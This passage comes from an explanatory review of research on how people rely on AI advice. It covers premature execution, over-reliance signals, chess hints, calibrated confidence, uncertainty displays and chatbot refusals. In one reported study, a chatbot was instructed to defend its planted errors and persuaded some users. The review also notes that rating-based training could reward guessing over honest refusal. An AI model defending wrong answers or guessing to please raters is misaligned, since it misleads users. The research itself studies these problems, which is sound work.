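A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. It puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at less than half those in the control group. But it also ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw results, and it shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, where the raw results show them doing worse. The researchers may have accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback. If so, the question about assumptions helped considerably, but the published paper doesn't resolve the contradiction.

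### Asking before carrying out a request

By the time users can review a draft, the AI has already made most of the decisions. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it *premature execution* when an AI carries out a request before the person has worked out what they want. For example, someone who is burnt out may ask a chatbot how to be more productive. A detailed timetable answers the request, but the person may follow it without considering why they are tired. An AI's first draft of an essay can similarly anchor the writer, who then edits its argument instead of looking for a better one.

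Jo and colleagues argue that having a chatbot ask clarifying questions first only partly helps, because methods for training chatbots to do this usually assume that the user has a fixed goal and has merely left out some details. They tried two of these methods on realistic requests for writing, teaching and advice. Chatbots trained with CollabLLM often produced a finished piece of work anyway, and those trained with STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help.

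The paper proposes that a chatbot should instead estimate how developed a person's ideas are. Someone with only a topic for a story would get questions about its main ideas, while someone with a full outline would get a draft. But a short request reveals little about the thinking behind it. A writer who has planned the whole story on paper may type the same sentence as one who has planned nothing, and would find the questions a nuisance. The paper offers examples and arguments but no experiment with users, so it can't show how often premature execution happens or whether better questions would prevent it.

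### Stopping early with a map or a chatbot

People can also settle on an answer too soon when they aren't using a chatbot. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, studied how people assess proposals for new data centres. Ten non-experts examined environmental maps and documents, and five of them also had a chatbot.

The researchers describe two forms of premature closure. In *assumption-driven closure*, people fill a gap in the evidence with what they already believe. One participant inferred that data centres might lower unemployment because "they hire a lot of people nearby". In *authority-driven closure*, people accept the chatbot's answer instead of checking. Those with the chatbot typically asked a factual question, read the reply and moved on, and one said they had looked at the documents much less because the AI was "very tempting". The study had only ten participants,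 so it can't show how common these patterns are. It also didn't test whether further reading would have changed anyone's conclusion.

The team then built EJAI, a system that links a chatbot to a map, cites a source for each claim and points out where evidence is missing. Users can also call up two invented characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, who argue about the same evidence. Fifteen people prepared for a simulated town hall meeting about a data centre, spending eight minutes with each of three tools. The researchers counted how often people checked claims and how often they accepted them.

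| | Map and documents | With an ordinary chatbot | EJAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a claim | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Accepted a claim | 6 | 13 | 5 |

EJAI gave people more to check and made checking easier, but did not require it. This fits the account of checking as a choice about effort. The counts are only descriptive, and because EJAI added several features at once, it is unclear which one mattered. People checked the map's figures less than the chatbot's claims, and one participant said the figures "felt, like, official".

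The characters had drawbacks. In a separate test of the software, the executive's replies covered 85% of the points they should have addressed, compared with 100% for the plain chatbot, because they left out evidence that didn't suit the role. They also included made-up claims, such as one about cooling with recycled water. People referred to local residents' testimony and similar evidence less often with EJAI (47 times, compared with 74 and 71 for the other tools), perhaps because the argument between the characters distracted them from it.

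### Interrupting only when it is worthwhile

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Ignoring the risk that people will drop correct answers,

value of an interruption = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the user would accept it × chance that the interruption exposes the error × cost of the error

Suppose a chatbot is wrong one time in 20, users accept 80% of its errors, a prompt to check the answer exposes half of those, and each error that goes unnoticed wastes an £8 bottle of iron feed. The prompt is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × £8, or 16 pence per answer. For someone who values their time at £12 an hour, that equals 48 seconds of their time. If a particular answer had an estimated 40% chance of being wrong, the prompt would be worth £1.28, or more than six minutes.

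A system might estimate the second term, the chance that a user would accept an error, from the user's behaviour. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that gave false information. They measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the finished summary and trip plan, and for the ranking, as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. The researchers used software to group similar stretches of activity and found five patterns.

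| Behaviour | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | five or six copies or pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | one to three, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task | no clear pattern | read the instructions or article carefully at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | went back to it for each item in the ranking | read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
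| Editing | scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long block | changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | no clear pattern |

Hesitation is the most surprising of these, because questioning an answer looks like good practice. These people questioned the same chatbot that had given the answer, which had been instructed to defend its errors, and it persuaded some of them. A detector that treated follow-up questions as a sign of care would have missed those people.

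The study doesn't report how accurately behaviour identifies people who over-rely. The software found 154 groups of similar activity, and the researchers kept 54. Each group's average over-reliance in the test data had to be within 0.15 of its average in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 18 of the 54 had clearly high or low over-reliance. Because the researchers used the test data to choose the groups, the match between the two averages is not independent evidence that the patterns would hold for new users. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say that they have too little data for a predictive model, and that the 15-minute limit on each task may have led people to copy for lack of time.

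Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms. The study classed the top quarter of scores as high over-reliance, which would be 50 people out of 200. If a detector flagged 70% of them and 20% of everyone else, it would flag 35 of the 50 and 30 of the other 150, so 30 of its 65 warnings (46%) would be false alarms. If only 10 of the 200 relied on the chatbot that heavily, it would flag 7 of them and 38 others, and 84% of its warnings would be false alarms.

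Someone who pastes every chatbot reply may need warnings, but if the chatbot is wrong one time in 20, 19 out of 20 of those warnings will concern a correct answer. The user's behaviour alone is therefore a weak reason to interrupt, but it would be more useful combined with some sign that the answer is doubtful or the stakes are high.

The interruption could also be small. Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose highlighting names and numbers in text that a user has just pasted, which would barely disturb the user if the alarm were false. They also suggest limiting how fast people can scroll, which would annoy anyone who had already read the text.

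### Time, annoyance and other tools

The main objection to all these designs is that they waste time and will drive people to tools that demand less thought. The added time varies widely. In the search experiment, students with prompts spent 1.9 minutes longer on average, but the margin of error runs from about two minutes less to nearly six minutes more. A compulsory 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 questions, which is a lot of time given that the forcing designs as a whole did not measurably improve overall accuracy.

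There is less evidence on whether people would stop using tools that slow them down. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to use each system frequently. The forcing designs scored an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for immediate suggestions and 3.13 for working without AI. Participants therefore preferred an AI that slowed them down to no AI, but in everyday life the alternative is usually another chatbot that answers at once and is easy to switch to.

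None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session or let them switch to a competing tool, so they can't show whether people would keep using a tool that slows them down. The closest evidence is Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, in which many people removed or bypassed an extension that forced them to use Google's AI Mode. This shows that people will go to some trouble to avoid a search tool they dislike, although AI Mode was not designed to make them think harder.

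People can also use such a tool without doing the thinking it is meant to encourage. Some students in Singh and colleagues' study ignored prompts that appeared while they were writing. The last prompt was to summarise what they had learned, and one student had Perplexity summarise the topic and then condensed its answer.

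## Advisers that hint, state their confidence or decline to answer

An AI adviser can flag a decision as important without recommending anything, give the probability that its answer is right, or decline to answer. All three leave more of the work to the user than a complete answer would, which may reduce over-reliance but may also lead people to miss or reject good advice.

### A flag or a move

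Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared hints with full advice in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. Computers play chess much better than people, so the advice was very accurate, and software can measure the quality of every move. In some games, the players saw the best move at certain critical moments. In others, they saw only a signal that the moment was critical. They also played games without help.

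Naming the move helped players most at that moment. But INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' own summary, reports that players then made more mistakes and took longer over the following moves, which they played without help. A flag helped less at the time, but players also did better afterwards. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the named moves "without calculating".

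Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received the move put in less effort and were less prepared for what came next. The move itself may also have been a problem, because a chess program assumes that perfect play will follow and may lead a club player into a position he doesn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) argues that an adviser who can step in only once should name the move with the best expected result given how the player is likely to continue. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing players who received a strong move with equally good players who found it themselves. Both groups would face the same position, but only the second would have worked out the move.

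Both kinds of help were better than none, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of the named moves. For expert players, flags brought more than 70% of that benefit. Novices gained less from them, probably because a flag helps only players who can find the right move once they know there is one.

### Fact-checking with a stated probability

A probability gives people both an answer and an idea of how much to doubt it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied how people combine an AI's probability with their own judgment. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They then gave their own probability, and anything above 50%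 counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

People got 73.5% of the statements right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%), but they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, it could only guess, and people got 62% right. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, where it was most reliable, people relied on it too little and did worse than they would have by following it.

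Distrust of the AI explains little of this. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the AI's probability and to their own evidence, using a standard model that works with odds:

final odds = (AI's odds)^*b* × (own odds)^*c*

If half of all statements are true and the two sources are independent, *b* and *c* should both be 1. The participants' weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4), while a participant's own search would justify only 30% (odds of 0.43). The correct odds are 4 × 0.43 = 1.7, or 63%, so she should answer "true". With the participants' weights, her odds are 4^0.8 × 0.43^1.6 = 0.78, or 44%, so she answers "false". She gives the AI slightly too little weight and treats her own search as much stronger evidence than it is.

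Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how much weight people give the AI would add only 0.1. The raw answers also show overconfidence. People were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false.

Radiologists in an earlier experiment had the opposite problem. They gave the AI too little weight, 0.26 compared with 0.87 for their own judgment. In the example, those weights lead to 41%, which is also on the wrong side of 50%. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Moehring about both experiments. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet seeing its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain.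 Moehring attributes the drop to radiologists treating the AI's assessment as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, telling amateurs how good an AI is would do little to reduce their under-reliance.

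### Less effort when the AI is confident

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. They also used the search link and other sources less. Most of this drop in effort was reasonable, since a search is less useful when the AI's answer is likely to be right.

Searching less and then overruling the AI anyway made less sense. People were particularly overconfident in answers they gave without using any outside source.

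The loss of effort had little effect on accuracy overall. In the second stage of the experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities spent 44.6 seconds per statement, compared with 48.3 for people who did not. The researchers estimated that this drop in effort made people's own evidence only 0.1 points less accurate. For statements to which the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, the estimated loss was 2.7 points.

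### Which cases to automate

If people do worse than a confident AI even when they can see its answer, it may be better not to ask them. Agarwal and colleagues worked out when this is the case using a single curve, *V*(*x*), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing an AI probability of *x*. Without a person, the AI's chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide when that chance is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide otherwise.

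The table applies the rule to 100 invented statements.

| AI's probability of "true" | Statements | AI alone correct | Person with AI correct | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 90% | 84% | AI |
| 60% | 20 | 60% | 65% | person |
| 40% | 20 | 60% | 63% | person |
| 10% | 20 | 90% | 80% | AI |

The AI alone gets 78 answers right, and people who see its probability every time get 75.2. Dividing the work gives 79.6 correct answers, 54 from the AI and 25.6 from people.

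The remaining decision is whether to show people the AI's probabilities for the 40 uncertain statements. People who know only that about half of these are true are in the same position as someone who sees 50%. If *V*(50%) is 62%, they get 24.8 right, compared with 25.6 when they see the probabilities, so showing the probabilities adds less than one correct answer per hundred statements. In a setting where confident advice made people stop thinking almost entirely, a vaguer signal might lead to better decisions.

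The calculation assumes that people respond to "50%" in the same way whether it describes one statement or the average of a group. This assumption let the researchers predict the results of designs that nobody had tried. They then tested five designs on about 2,000 new people.

| Design | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
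| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions from the first stage. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. The assumption is therefore not exactly true, but it was close enough to rank the designs.

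Dividing the work between people and the AI worked best, and showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added almost nothing. But when people must make every decision, as the public may prefer for fact-checking, seeing the probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Showing three levels of probability worked as well as showing exact figures, so simple displays like the coloured light for doctors may work too, though these three levels were calibrated percentages rather than colours.

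Under-reliance reduces accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the web, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. The best division of work would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, although a better reputation might make them follow it more.

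### When a confidence signal helps

To calibrate the probabilities in this experiment, the researchers grouped statements by the AI's raw score and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. This requires a large set of questions with known answers, which is hard to get for the open questions people ask chatbots.

Suppose again that an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone would get 60% right. This time the AI marks 80 of its answers "90% sure" and the other 20 "40% sure". If these confidence levels are calibrated, 72 of the first group and 8 of the second are right. The person accepts the first group, works out the other 20 herself and gets 12 of them right. Her total is 84, four more than if she had accepted all of the AI's answers.

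Now suppose the marks look the same but barely track accuracy, and the AI is right on 65 of the 80 answers and 15 of the 20. The same strategy gives her 65 + 12 = 77, three fewer than the 80 she would get by copying everything. The AI understated its confidence in 20 mostly good answers, which led her to rely on it too little. If it had instead marked all 100 answers "90% sure", she would have had no way to pick out the doubtful ones. As in the film quiz, checking would also have seemed less useful than it was.

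Even calibrated marks can cause under-reliance, because questions that are hard for the AI may be hard for the person too. If she could answer only 6 of the 20 doubtful questions correctly, she would get 2 fewer right by rejecting the AI's answers, 8 of which are correct. A low mark shows that the AI's answer is less reliable than usual, but she also needs to know whether her own is any better. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

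Users also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who used AI at least weekly. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a well-calibrated "85%" would therefore discourage her from checking.

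### Numbers, wording and sources in chatbot answers

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the right one. Some screenshots had a confidence label, a percentage, cautious or confident wording, or source icons. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

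On a five-point scale, people rated answers labelled high-confidence as 0.15 points more accurate than answers labelled low-confidence. They rated right answers about 0.15 points above wrong ones, so an uninformative label affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. People trusted answers with plain confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages. All these effects were small, and the experiment measured opinions rather than decisions.

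After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a measurable difference to trust. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, with larger falls when the signal had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it would also lead users to reject good answers.

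*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured the decisions of 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person got eight hard medical questions, and each question came with two possible answers and a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Half the replies were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, and the other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole reply, for each reasoning step or for each word. Everyone could open links or search the web.

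| Uncertainty shown | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| For the whole reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| For each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays measurably improved accuracy or helped people tell right advice from wrong. Confidence scores for each word made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. This may be because most words in a fluent reply are predictable, so little of the text looks doubtful. A model can assign a high probability to the next word even when the sentence is false.

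Scores for each step had a different effect. People opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without any scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They stopped looking sooner even though they were less sure of their own answers, perhaps because inspecting the steps felt like checking. Their accuracy did not measurably fall, so the experiment doesn't show that they stopped too soon.

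The scores were probably too poor to help. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of current methods. They also calculated the scores differently for each display, using the model's own estimates for replies and steps but word probabilities for words, so the results can't show which level of detail would work best if the scores were equally good.

An AI's wording can matter as much as the numbers it gives. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. Warren and colleagues report that another experiment, by a group led by Kim, found that people were more confident in their answers when the AI gave sources. People who checked those sources were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but they still sometimes relied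 on it too much.

### When a chatbot declines to answer

A chatbot that is too unsure to give a useful answer can decline to answer, which would have left people in the film quiz to rely on their own knowledge. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react. They showed 599 American participants 18 general questions each, with prepared replies. The chatbot answered every question for one group and declined two or four for the others, either without explanation or with a short reason, such as having found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers it gave were wrong.

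On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was roughly 3.8 for right answers, 3.0 for wrong ones and 1.2 for unexplained refusals. People rated the wrong answers 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones, so they did not simply mistake them for right answers. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

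Refusals had no measurable effect on people's overall opinion of the chatbot, a score that combined trust with qualities such as usefulness and friendliness. The exception was people with a high need for closure, who gave the chatbot that always answered a rating 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had the most need for protection from wrong answers.

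When a chatbot sometimes declined to answer, people did not rate its other answers as more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But these refusals showed no discernment, because they replaced as many right answers as wrong ones. The remaining answers were therefore no more reliable than those of the chatbot that never declined. People might well come to trust a chatbot more if its refusals replaced mostly wrong answers and they could see the results.

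The participants also had no use for the answers, so a wrong one did them no harm. Someone asking about a drug dose might prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, at least after learning it was wrong. AI companies often use people's ratings to train their models, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this could reward guessing. Even an answer that was certain to be wrong would get a higher satisfaction score in this experiment than a refusal with a good explanation.

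The experiment recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether people would have rephrased the question, searched elsewhere or given up. In the fact-checking experiment, people judged the uncertain statements almost as well without the AI, but they had a search link beside each one and earned money for correct answers. A chatbot user whose question is refused can ask another chatbot that will guess.
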